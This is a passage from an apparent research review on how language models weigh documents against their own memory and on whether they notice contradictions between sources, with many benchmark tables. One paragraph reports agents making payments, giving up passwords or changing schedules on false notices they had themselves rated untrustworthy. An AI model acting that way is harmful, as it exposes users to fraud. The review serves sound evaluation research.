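| Model | Law: from memory | Law: true text | Law: altered text | Medicine: from memory | Medicine: true text | Medicine: altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 64.1% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |
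| Mistral 3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 67.6% | 68.8% | 13.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 80.7% | 82.9% | 51.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |

In law, six of the seven models scored lower with the altered documents than the 25% they would have got by guessing among the four options. Altering only a fifth of the text lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 88.4% with the genuine documents to 35.7%.

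Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are especially fragile in law. Their results support this only for the two gpt-oss models, which kept more than half of their medical answers right. Compared with answering from memory, the other five lost more accuracy in medicine than in law. Llama's accuracy fell by 51 points in medicine and 15 in law.

They also argue that larger models defer more to false authority, because gpt-oss-120b did worse than the much smaller Qwen3 8B on the altered legal texts. But those two models come from different developers. Within the gpt-oss family, the two sizes scored almost the same, and the larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one. In medicine, Omar and colleagues found that larger models generally accepted fewer false claims.

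The legal test also measures something different from MedMisBench. The models often didn't know the legal answer from memory, so many of their mistakes can't have come from abandoning a correct belief. They had to rely on the documents, and a regulation with a changed date may contain no sign of the error. To catch it, a model would need to remember the real date or check the official source.

### Is the model just following instructions?

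People usually supply a text because they want the model to use it. A lawyer who pastes in a contract wants an answer based on that contract, not on what contracts normally contain. On this view, a model that follows a false text is behaving as it should, but the tests count this as a failure.

The objection is partly right about MedMisBench, whose main test adds a sentence to the question without telling the model how far to trust it. Some of these sentences describe a local hospital protocol, and a doctor who works there might reasonably want an answer that follows it. The objection is also partly right about the bare assertions in Linzmayer and Elhadad's test, since a user who says "the answer is B" may be asking for an explanation of B.

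But obedience can't account for most of the failures. In a smaller test of 600 questions, Zhou and colleagues warned the models that the added text might be false, and told them to ignore it if it conflicted with the case or with accepted medical knowledge. Attack success fell from 62.3% to 48.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 39.0% to 28.5% for Claude and from 67.5% to 57.4% for Qwen3.6-27B. An obedient model would have ignored the false sentence. (Jeripity Venkata's instruction to rely on memory worked far better, but his questions asked for single facts and not for a judgement about a case.)

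The objection applies less to the study by Omar and colleagues, because the task was to find errors. A model that accepted the cold-milk advice failed to do what the user had asked. Molfetta and colleagues' prompt allowed models to disregard text that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading. Models therefore didn't have to follow the altered documents, but this permission doesn't help a model that can't recognise the alterations.

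Obedience seems to explain some failures of AI agents. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices asking for payments, passwords or changes to schedules. The organisations were fictional, so the models had no memorised facts to check the notices against. Each model first rated how credible the notice was, and a user then asked it to act on the notice with simulated tools. The models took the harmful action on 27% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) to 99% (Qwen3-14B) of the notices they had themselves rated untrustworthy.

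Asking for the rating also made the models more careful. Without it, the rate of harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average, and from 29% to 48% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. A test that first asks a model whether it trusts a text will therefore make the model look safer than it is for users who give only the task.

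## Telling an update from a falsehood

The real Devers trade and the forged one contradict a model's memory equally, so the model needs other cues to tell them apart. The main ones are whether the fact can change, when the text was written and the question asked, how reliable the source is, whether independent sources agree, and what the user wants done with the text.

### How far one document should change a belief

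Bayes' rule can combine the first four cues. Each possible answer starts with a probability. The rule multiplies that probability by the chance that the document would read as it does if that answer were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

In this invented example, a question has eleven possible answers, one in the model's memory and ten rivals. A document gives the true answer 90% of the time and each wrong answer 1% of the time. The document in this case gives one of the rivals.

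| | Birthplace | Player's team |
|---|---|---|
| Memory's answer, beforehand | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Each rival, beforehand | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Document's answer × 0.90 | 0.0018 | 0.036 |
| Memory's answer × 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.006 |
| The nine other rivals together × 0.01 | 0.00018 | 0.0036 |
| **Document's answer, afterwards** | **15%** | **79%** |
| Memory's answer, afterwards | 83% | 13% |

The same document is probably wrong about the birthplace but probably right about the team. In both cases, it multiplies the odds of its answer against the model's stored answer by 90. Those odds start at 1 to 490 for the birthplace and 1 to 15 for the team, because players can change teams but not birthplaces. They therefore end at about 1 to 5 for the birthplace and 6 to 1 for the team.

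Source reliability and independent corroboration also affect how probable a new answer is. If the source gives the right team only half the time, and each wrong one 5% of the time, the probability that its answer is correct reaches only 29%. A second, independent document giving the same birthplace raises that answer's probability from 15% to 94%, while a copy of the first document leaves it at 15%. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) applies the same rule to an AI agent's stored beliefs, with an example error rate of 1% instead of 10%. A source with that error rate would raise the probability of even the new birthplace to about 66%.

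The example assumes that errors are spread evenly across the ten wrong answers, which is reasonable for accidental mistakes but not for deliberate falsehoods. If every faulty document named the same wrong team, as copies of one forgery would, the team in the document would reach only 27%.

The starting probabilities also have to be estimated. The 0.60 for the team, for example, should be higher a week after the knowledge cutoff and lower three years later. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) proposed predicting how long a fact will stay true and lowering the model's confidence accordingly. By the paper's own account, this fails when a fact changes unusually early. For instance, it doesn't help if a fact predicted to change once a decade changes after a year.

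### Mutability: do models use what they know?

Models seem to distinguish facts that can change from facts that can't. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the MULAN benchmark, found that the confidence and internal representations of six models differed between these mutable and immutable facts. Wallat and colleagues (ACL Findings, 2026) built the WikiRecentChanges dataset to test whether models use this distinction when a text contradicts them.

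They took about 2,400 facts that changed during 2025 from the database Wikidata, and a similar number of stable ones. A Qwen3 model wrote a true passage and a false one for each, three or four sentences long. For the baseball player Juan Soto, this gives four cases:

- *Stable fact, true passage*: he was born in Santo Domingo. Nothing is in dispute.
- *Stable fact, false passage*: he was born in Havana. The model should reject this, because birthplaces don't change.
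- *Changed fact, true passage*: he plays for the New York Mets. The model should accept this, because players move.
- *Changed fact, false passage*: he plays for the Chicago White Sox. Mutability is no help here, since this is as plausible as the Mets.

The prompt told the models to judge critically whether to trust the passage and not to use it just because it was there, so a model that repeated a falsehood wasn't simply following instructions. The table gives the results in percent for the three cases with a possible conflict. The second column covers only facts the model answered correctly closed-book.

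| Model | Stable, false passage: took the falsehood | Same, known facts only | Changed, true passage: answered correctly | Changed, false passage: took the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 95.1 | 91.2 | 83.0 | 91.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 94.0 | 91.2 | 83.2 | 88.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 91.3 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2 | 77.6 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.2 | 68.0 | 77.9 | 84.6 |
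| Phi-4-mini | 76.4 | 64.3 | 68.0 | 75.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58.6 | 38.2 | 51.5 | 44.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.8 | 43.0 | 63.7 | 60.6 |

Models that resisted falsehoods better also tended to resist updates. OLMo-3-7B accepted falsehoods about stable facts 91.3% of the time and answered 78.5% of questions about changed facts correctly. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 57.8% and 63.7%.

The trade-off isn't exact. As the first section showed, if a model follows the text at a fixed rate, whether the text is true or false, its scores on corrections and falsehoods add up to 100 points. A fair version of this sum uses stable facts that the model knew and changed facts that it had wrong. OLMo-3-7B got 18.4% of the stable facts and 78.4% of the changed facts right, for a total of 97. Totals for the eight models ranged from 93 to 118, with gpt-oss-120b the highest (56.6 + 60.9). Most of the models could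 therefore barely tell an update from a falsehood, and gpt-oss-120b did somewhat better.

The reasoning traces suggest where models fail to tell an update from a falsehood. The researchers had a Qwen3 model check 1,000 traces for stable facts with false passages and 1,000 for changed facts with true ones. With false passages, Qwen3-8B identified a conflict with its memory in only 17% of traces, although half of the answers were in its memory. The larger gpt-oss-120b identified one in 42%. It also considered whether the fact could change in 79% of these traces, but used that to accept or reject the passage in only 3.5%. Even when it had noted that a birthplace is permanent, it hardly ever used this as a reason to reject a new one. For changed facts, it considered whether the fact could change in 91% of traces and used that to judge the passage in 63%.

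Wallat and colleagues then gave the models the current date and their knowledge cutoff, and asked them to pay special attention to whether the answer changes over time. For changed facts, the share of gpt-oss-120b's traces containing such reasoning rose from 20% to about 60%. The paper concludes that this did not improve accuracy, which is true of stable facts. With false passages about those, gpt-oss-120b gave the right answer 33.6% of the time before and 33.9% after. On changed facts, the prompt made gpt-oss-20b more likely to accept both true and false passages. Its accuracy with true passages rose from 51.5% to 71.6%, but the share of falsehoods it accepted also rose, from 44.7% to 68.9%.

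The stable and changed groups both include facts that don't fit the label. About 27% of the stable facts concern citizenship, political party or religion, which people can change. About 19% of the changed facts are awards, and winning a new award doesn't make the old one false. Better-sorted facts might show models using mutability a little more. Testing stronger models would also help, since all eight were open-weight and most were small.

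### Dates

When knowing whether a fact can change doesn't settle a conflict, dates should help, since a later page about a player's team usually supersedes an earlier one. But a date shows only when someone wrote a text, not whether it still applies.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested this in *Stale-Document Poisoning* with advice and rules that were once correct. For example, American courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine of deferring to federal agencies for four decades, until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. For each of 50 such reversals, they showed four models the same historical document twice and changed only the date the model was supposed to be answering on. The document still applied on the earlier date but not on the later one.

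Changing the date alone made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also stated when the old rule had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 when the information was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table. The smaller models improved less. However, once the prompt gives the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. Outdated guidelines rarely state when they were replaced, so in practice the model or the retrieval system would have to find that date elsewhere.

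Models can also use the wrong date. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page, each with its revision date. In one pair, the hockey player Jordan Harris plays for the Columbus Blue Jackets in the older version and the Boston Bruins in the newer. Each version also had a collection date, the day a program had supposedly downloaded it. This date has no bearing on which version is right.

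The researchers asked for Harris's team on a particular day, when the newer version was already available. They labeled one version with that day as its collection date and the other with the day after, then swapped the dates. When the older version had the date in the question, accuracy across 595 pages fell by 38 to 51 points in five open-weight models. On a smaller set of pages, accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points when the researchers explicitly told the models not to choose by collection date.

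The newest models in the test were mostly unaffected by the irrelevant date. On 128 pages, the swap lowered the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by at most 2.3 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Resisting one misleading cue doesn't show that a model can recognise from a document alone that it is out of date.

### Sources and agreement

Models prefer some sources to others. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about invented people, places and products, and attributed each table to an invented source. Because the subjects and sources were invented, the models couldn't rely on memory or on a source's real reputation. They generally ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users last.

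Repetition overturned this ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's. When two different users supported the claim but their names stood above a single table, the models kept to the government's version. By the logic of the worked example this is backwards, because a second independent source should count for a lot and a copy for nothing. (Two social media users may of course have copied each other.)

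A bare claim gives a model less information to judge it by. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on common-sense and arithmetic questions. The prompt contained an assertion, from either the user or a document, that one option was correct. Models that had the answer wrong accepted a correct assertion 78–90% of the time on average, depending on the source and the question set, but those that had it right kept their answer against a wrong assertion only 31–41% of the time. The models favored documents somewhat over users, and training the raw models into assistants strengthened that preference.

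The claims came with no date or evidence, so the models' best cue was how sure they were of their own answers. The two rates add up to more than 100%, so the models made some use of that cue or of the claims' content. A model that used its confidence well would have kept far more of its correct answers to arithmetic questions, which it can check for itself.

### What the task asks for

Sometimes the task determines which source a model should follow, regardless of which is true, as with the lawyer's contract in the last section. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) held the facts constant and varied the task for five open-weight models and GPT-5.2. They first identified which of two documented answers to a question each model believed. They then showed the model a passage supporting that answer, a plausible passage supporting the other answer, or an absurd passage. For example, a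 model might believe that boulders from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, while the absurd passage might attribute them to a dance party of tiny aliens.

The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5-14B. The first and last rows are F1 scores, and the middle two are accuracy in percent.

| Task | Passage agrees with memory | Plausible contradiction | Absurd contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
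| Copy out the sentence that answers the question | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Answer only from the passage | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Answer only from memory | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Combine memory and passage | 89.9 | 62.7 | 61.1 |

Conflict between the passage and the model's memory did no harm when the model only had to copy. Memory interfered when the model had to answer from the passage, especially if the passage was absurd. Contradictory passages also interfered with answering from memory, and plausible ones did so more than absurd ones. GPT-5.2 had the same difficulty with the memory task, despite instructions to ignore everything it was given. Its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one.

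A change that makes a model better at one task can make it much worse at another. Adding an explanation to the plausible passage raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the passage task from 70.2% to 85.5% but lowered its accuracy on the memory task from 25.7% to 4.1%.

In the combined task, a model facing a contradiction had to give both answers. Giving just one of them correctly gets an F1 score of 67, so scores just above 60 mean the model usually gave only one. It gave exactly the right pair in 2.1% of cases with a plausible contradiction. The 89.9 for agreeing passages isn't a fair baseline, because those passages had only one answer.

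GPT-5.2's result on the memory task looks much worse than the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 under a similar instruction in Jeripity Venkata's study, but the questions differed, which may explain much of the gap. Jeripity Venkata's questions had settled answers, while Sun and colleagues used disputed questions for which real sources support both answers, so a plausible passage could change an answer the model only weakly favored.

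#### Models as judges

A model that grades answers against an answer key should also follow the key over its own memory, because the task requires it. If the key lists Devers with the Giants but the model's memory has him with Boston, the model may mark a correct, updated answer as wrong. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of two people on 50 responses. Cohen's kappa was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person. In some of the disagreements, GPT-4o had graded by its own knowledge.

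In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the correct answer in the key with a wrong one. Thirteen judges then graded one response that matched the new key and one that didn't. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than chance. The drop almost disappeared when the new key matched the judge's own answer, which suggests that memory was the cause.

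Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5's score fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, which counts against Sun and colleagues' suggestion that the problem may be worse in frontier models. Reasoning also seems to help. Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while its thinking version fell from 99.0% to 85.2%.

### Should a model always defer to the text?

Some research treats a model's reliance on memory as the error to remove. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) gives an example in which a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but a model with outdated memory still answers that there were two. The arguments for always following the document are practical. Someone chose the collection because they trust it more than the model, readers can check an answer against a document but not against a model's memory, and following the document makes the system predictable.

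*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) points out that how much a statement changes a Bayesian's beliefs depends on how reliable they think its source is, and that taking the statement at its word means assuming perfect reliability. In the worked example, that assumption would give the new birthplace a probability of 100% instead of 15%. Ahmed and colleagues measured the effect of outdated documents. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 37% of its correct medical answers without any instruction to trust the document, and 75% when instructed to follow the document in case of conflict.

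The opposing view is that a model should judge whether to trust the context. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) calls the goal "situated faithfulness", which means answering correctly whether or not the context is correct. The score is the average of a model's accuracy with true contexts and with false ones. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers. It scores 50% if it always defers to the context and 60% if it always ignores it. If it could tell true contexts from false ones perfectly, it would score 80%, the average of 100% with true contexts and 60% with false ones.

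That average gives false texts as much weight as true ones, but few real collections are half false. If 95% of the documents are right, the same model is right 95% of the time by always deferring to them and 98% of the time by weighing them perfectly. Weighing can gain only 3 points, and a model that weighs badly will lose more than that by rejecting true documents, as gpt-oss-120b did when it missed over a third of the changed facts. Deferring is therefore the better policy for a well-kept company handbook with models like these. Models can gain much more from weighing on the open web or in a medical archive full of superseded guidelines. A short note that the text contradicts what the model learned would be useful under either policy.

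## Noticing that documents contradict each other

A model has to notice a conflict before it can use dates, sources or independent support to settle it. Suppose a user asks when the town council will hold its public meeting on a new bus route, and a search returns two undated notices from the council. One gives Tuesday 12 May and the other Tuesday 19 May, and both give 7 p.m. at the central library. The model replies, "The meeting is on Tuesday 12 May at 7 p.m. at the central library." Every detail in the reply comes from a notice, but the user can't tell that the other notice gives a different date.

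*Conflict Blindness* (Kurfalı, 2026) uses its title term for an answer that follows one part of the context and leaves out the part that contradicts it. Unlike a hallucinated answer, such an answer has support in the context, so a test that only checks whether some document supports the answer would pass the reply about 12 May.

Noticing covers three separate acts:

- *Registering the contradiction*: the model takes in that the two dates are incompatible, whether or not its answer shows it.
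- *Reporting it unasked*: asked only for the date, the model gives both and says that the notices disagree.
- *Finding it on request*: told to look for contradictions, the model points out the two dates.

A tester who sees only a model's answers can't directly measure whether it noticed that documents contradict each other. The model may notice a contradiction without mentioning it, and asking it to look for contradictions may prompt a comparison it would not otherwise have made.

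Models can report far fewer contradictions than they are able to find. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two incompatible personas in one prompt. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, the models said no in 33% of responses and mentioned some tension in another 63%. In ordinary tasks, they stated the incompatibility in 7% of responses, mentioned a tension in 43% and mentioned neither in 50%. Llama 3.1 8B had the widest gap between the two settings, while Gemini Flash-Lite raised the conflict unasked more often than the others. These were conflicts between instructions, and models may treat documents differently. The direct question also hints at a problem, so some of the 96% of responses that noted incompatibility or tension may reflect a habit of finding tension whenever asked about it.

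### Three answers in one long text

In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) tested whether models report contradictions. They adapted a common test in which a model must find one sentence hidden in a long text, and hid three incompatible statements in about 5,000 words of Wikipedia. In one version, each statement names a different capital for the invented country Xaltruvia (Dralveth, Fyrundell or Zequarith). Nothing in the text favors any of the three. The prompt consisted of the text, the question and the word "Answer:".

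Across ten models, 82.6% of responses gave a single name, 14.2% offered more than one, and 3.1% declined or expressed uncertainty. The share with a single name ranged from 64.6% for Qwen2.5-32B to 98.2% for Gemma 2 9B. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this result when it says that models "almost always" fail to signal uncertainty, since about one response in six did signal it.

The average also leaves out the strongest models the researchers tried, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In a pilot with 50 texts, both consistently detected the contradiction and usually refused to pick a name. Kurfalı and Östling didn't test them further, partly to save money, and the only commercial models in the full results are the small GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano.

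When models did pick a name, they favored the one they had seen most often. In the simplest layout, stating a name five times instead of once multiplied by 63 the odds that Llama 3.1 8B would prefer it, and by 2.3 the odds that Llama 3.3 70B would. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The abstract also reports a bias towards recent statements, those later in the text, but the paper's own analysis finds no general effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, the direction of the bias depended on the layout. Compared with the odds of preferring the first statement, the odds of preferring the last were about an eighth as high when all three statements were together at the start of the text, and about 14 times as high when they were spread out near the end.

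Even the spelling of the names affected the answers. On the question about the capital, Llama 3.1 8B gave Zequarith about one-twelfth the odds it gave Dralveth. A confident answer in this test can therefore depend on something irrelevant to whether it is true.

Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, repeated the exercise with newer models and real news articles. They inserted two conflicting sentences that, for example, named different men as the original lead vocalist of the same invented band. Each prompt ended with an instruction to answer with only the full name. In texts of about 1,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 2 of 3,000 answers. Without the instruction, it gave both in 1,113, or 37%. GPT-5-nano's count rose from 1 to 367.

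The near-zero rates are thus partly due to the instruction to give one name, which left the models no room to report a conflict. But even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 gave a single name 63% of the time. Most of the texts mixed two languages, which makes conflicts harder to detect, as the first section explained, but single-language texts gave much the same result with the instruction in place (2 of 600). The reasoning models also ran at their lowest effort setting, and longer thinking might have revealed more conflicts.

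### An older test: several people with one name

*Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) had already measured how much a warning helps. Its benchmark, WhoQA, has 5,152 ambiguous questions about people or things that share a name, like the George Washington example in the first section. Each question comes with a Wikipedia passage for each namesake, and a response counts as correct only if it includes every answer. The passages don't really contradict each other, but a model that gives only one answer leaves out the others, as it could with a real contradiction.

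The table shows a model's accuracy in percent when it saw one passage at a time, when it saw all of them without a warning that they conflicted, and when the prompt included that warning and worked examples.

| Model | One passage | All passages, no warning | All passages, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97.1 | 53.7 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.9 | 36.0 | 58.9 |
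| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9 | 28.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 95.5 | 9.9 | 51.9 |

The models could read each passage, so the drop in the middle column comes from having several at once. But a low score doesn't always mean that a model missed the conflict. Pham and colleagues read up to 100 responses per model in which every answer was missing. GPT-3.5 gave no answer in 99% of its sample, and often pointed out instead that several people shared the name and asked which one the user meant. The scoring rule counts that as a failure, although it is a reasonable reply.

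The paper also concludes that models are less sensitive to subtle conflicts, because models given no warning did better on questions with more than four answers than on those with fewer. The results only weakly support this. Six of the eleven models did better on those questions, four did worse and one scored the same, and four of the six belong to the Qwen1.5 family. The number of answers is also a poor measure of subtlety. Two notices that differ in a single date are hard to tell apart because so much else matches.

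### ConflictScore: counting the disputed claims

A single-answer question has one place where a conflict can show up, but a report written from ten documents has many. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, proposed a measure for such longer answers. It has three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into simple factual claims.
2. It compares each claim with each document separately, and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.
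3. A program counts the claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts, and divides by the total number of claims.

In the paper's example, four of six claims are disputed in this way, which gives a ConflictScore of 0.67 (lower is better). FActScore, an older measure, would give the same answer a perfect 1.0 because each claim has at least one supporting document. A second version of ConflictScore averages the share of relevant documents that contradict each claim, to distinguish an even split from a single contradicting document.

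The reply about the bus meeting contains about four claims: the topic, the date, the time and the place. Only the date is disputed, so the score is 0.25. The score gives every claim the same weight, so it is low even though the reply may send someone to the library a week early.

A document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it. This rule takes the place of a separate check on whether the answer acknowledges the conflict. If the model writes "The notices give either 12 May or 19 May", each notice supports half of the sentence, so the claim isn't counted as disputed. This works only if the first step doesn't split the sentence. If it is split into "One notice gives 12 May" and "Another gives 19 May", both may count as disputed, and an honest answer gets a bad score.

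Liu and colleagues first tested the labelling on 2,293 claims with documents, of which 1,280 were disputed. Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90.1% of the disputed claims, and 98.0% of the claims it flagged were disputed. The researchers examined 50 of its errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the reference labels.

They then had three models write short reports on 100 subjects that web pages disagree about, such as infinite scrolling in web design. One prompt didn't mention conflict, another asked the model to be cautious and hedge, and a third gave detailed rules for attributing statements and noting disagreements. The table shows the average share of disputed claims.

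| Model | No mention of conflict | Asked to hedge | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

About half of the claims in these reports conflicted with at least one document, and instructions hardly changed that. The scoring may partly explain this, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Rules about attribution encourage sentences such as "A reports X, and B reports Y", which the first scoring step splits into two one-sided claims. The last column may therefore include reports that present both sides fairly.

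Showing a model its disputed claims had a clearer effect. Liu and colleagues gave four models search results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They used ConflictScore to flag disputed claims in each answer and asked the model to answer again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 to 1.9 points from a more careful prompt alone. On the questions with flagged conflicts, the second attempt corrected 37–74% of wrong answers and made fewer than 4% of right ones wrong. The team did not test a second attempt without the flags, so some of the gain may come from trying again.

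### Models as contradiction detectors

When contradiction detection is the whole task, a tester has to count false alarms as well as misses. The F1 score, mentioned earlier, combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of real contradictions found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector's F1 score is high only if its precision and recall are both high. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, to check pairs of texts for contradictions. On FEVER, a collection of claims paired with Wikipedia evidence, it had a precision of 79.4% and a recall of 83.1%, for an F1 of 81.2%. Because 450 of the 1,050 pairs were contradictions, a detector that flagged every pair would have a precision of 43%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 60%.

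The detector did worse on contradictions that people had found in Wikipedia, identifying 67.4% of 190 pairs. It found 75.2% of the explicit contradictions but only 53.6% of those that require some inference. All the pairs were real contradictions, so this test can't measure false alarms and has no meaningful F1. In the full system, a filter first selects passages that are similar enough to compare. Only 84.2% of the Wikipedia pairs passed it, which would reduce the share found to 59.5%.

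Zahweh and colleagues also tested the detector on PDF documents in which they had changed some of the answers. It typically missed pairs that, like the two council notices, were identical apart from one name or number. It mentioned the difference in its explanation but treated it as immaterial.

Recall also depended on the prompt. With the standard prompt, the detector found a contradictory claim about as often among five consistent ones (84.3%) as on its own (85.3%). Another prompt asked it to confirm that both texts concerned the same entity, period and attribute and gave incompatible values. With this prompt, recall fell from 86.3% for a single claim to 52.0% for six, apparently because the format made the model settle on one pair of claims and ignore the rest.

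Better detection did not clearly improve the final answers. When a simulated user resolved each conflict that the detector flagged in newly uploaded documents, the share of affected questions on which the answering model received an altered passage fell from 85% to 18%. Accuracy on those questions rose only from 61.0% to 63.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

#### Contracts and policies

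Checking legal documents is a natural use for such a detector, since a company may have hundreds of contracts and policies that nobody has compared. For *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) generated 50 documents for an invented aerospace company and planted contradictions in them. For example, the company promises to submit all its compliance reports by 30 March 2024 in one document and by 15 April in another.

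GPT-4o had an F1 of 75.3% on contradictions within one document and 46.9% on contradictions between two. Adding a small language model trained to recognise implication raised these to 89.5% and 70.9%. GPT-4o found a larger share of the contradictions between documents (88.2%) than of those within one (76.3%), although the paper concludes that contradictions between documents are much harder to detect. Its F1 was lower between documents because of false alarms. The published rates imply that it flagged 141 of the 306 pairs of passages from different documents, and only 45 of these were real contradictions. A detector may, for example, flag two deadlines as contradictory when they belong to different procedures.

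The comparison is also uneven because real contradictions made up about 17% of pairs from different documents and 38% of pairs from a single document, and precision falls when contradictions are rarer. Most pairs were in the test because at least one detector had flagged them, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary text should be lower.

*Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) found the opposite order. Contradictions between two documents were the easiest to detect, and accuracy on contradictions within one document ranged from 0.6% to 45.6%. The difference may come from the tasks. In the legal test, a program first picked out sentences that might conflict and the model judged them in pairs, so the model didn't have to find two sentences far apart in a long document.

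People also overlook contradictions. When Mantravadi and colleagues asked human reviewers to rate the altered legal documents, the reviewers noticed a contradiction in only 43% of cases.

### How far asking closes the gap

In office tasks, a model often has to notice a contradiction while meeting other demands. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from queries that people had sent to company systems in China, in fields including medicine, law and finance. Each query came with about eight requirements on average, such as a format, a tone or a rule for citations. In 309 cases, the retrieved documents contradicted each other, and a response passed only if it explicitly said so.

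None of the 13 models did so even half the time. DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 44.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 42.3%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 26.9% and GPT-4.1 reached 18.5%. Reasoning helped in some model families. DeepSeek-R1 beat the standard DeepSeek-V3.1 by about 14 points, but Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning was only 1 point ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 without it.

GPT-4.1's result is surprising because the same model consistently noticed the contradiction about Xaltruvia's three capitals. The question in that test was only about the capital. In a company report with eight requirements, the contradiction may concern one detail among many, and a model can complete most of the task without mentioning it. This probably explains the different results, though the tests also differ in language and material.

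Some of the EnterpriseRAG prompts included explicit rules for handling problematic evidence, such as citing both sides of a conflict. All 13 models recognised conflicts significantly more often in those cases. Miao and colleagues didn't assign the rules at random, so the cases with rules may have been easier in other ways. Even with the rules, many conflicts went unreported. GPT-4.1 reported about 57 conflicts in total, so it missed at least about half of the 113 cases with such rules.

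A language model also wrote 282 of the 309 conflicts, but the tested models recognised these artificial conflicts about as often as the 27 natural ones (32% and 36% on average).

Asking a model to look for contradictions works better than generally advising it to be careful, but it still misses some. Östling and Kurfalı cite a 2025 study by Lovering and colleagues in which leading models, told to search for contradictions, found about 60% of those planted in documents. When the models searched for naturally occurring contradictions, only about half of those they reported were real. A narrow question, such as "Do these notices give the same date?", is therefore the most promising request for the bus meeting, but a user who already suspects the date has little need for the model to notice the problem.

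## Choosing between documents that contradict each other

A model that notices a contradiction still has to decide what to tell the user. In the council example, nothing favors 12 May over 19 May, so a good answer gives both dates and suggests checking with the council. Other contradictions need different answers, depending on why the documents disagree.

Some findings seem to disagree only because researchers obtained them under different conditions. In *BioDivergence*, Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues (2026) describe two studies of a hospital bacterium. One reports that a cut-off of 2 mg/L correctly identifies samples that the antibiotic colistin can treat, and the other reports that the same cut-off misclassifies 30% of resistant samples. The first study took place in Greek intensive care units and the second in Thailand, with different strains and laboratory methods, so both results can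 be right. Both could even hold in one hospital, since the first concerns treatable bacteria and the second resistant ones. Hossain and colleagues list a dozen kinds of difference that can explain such disagreements, including the patients, the period and how a study defines its outcome. Any two studies differ in some of these ways, though, so a model also needs a reason to think the difference affected the result.

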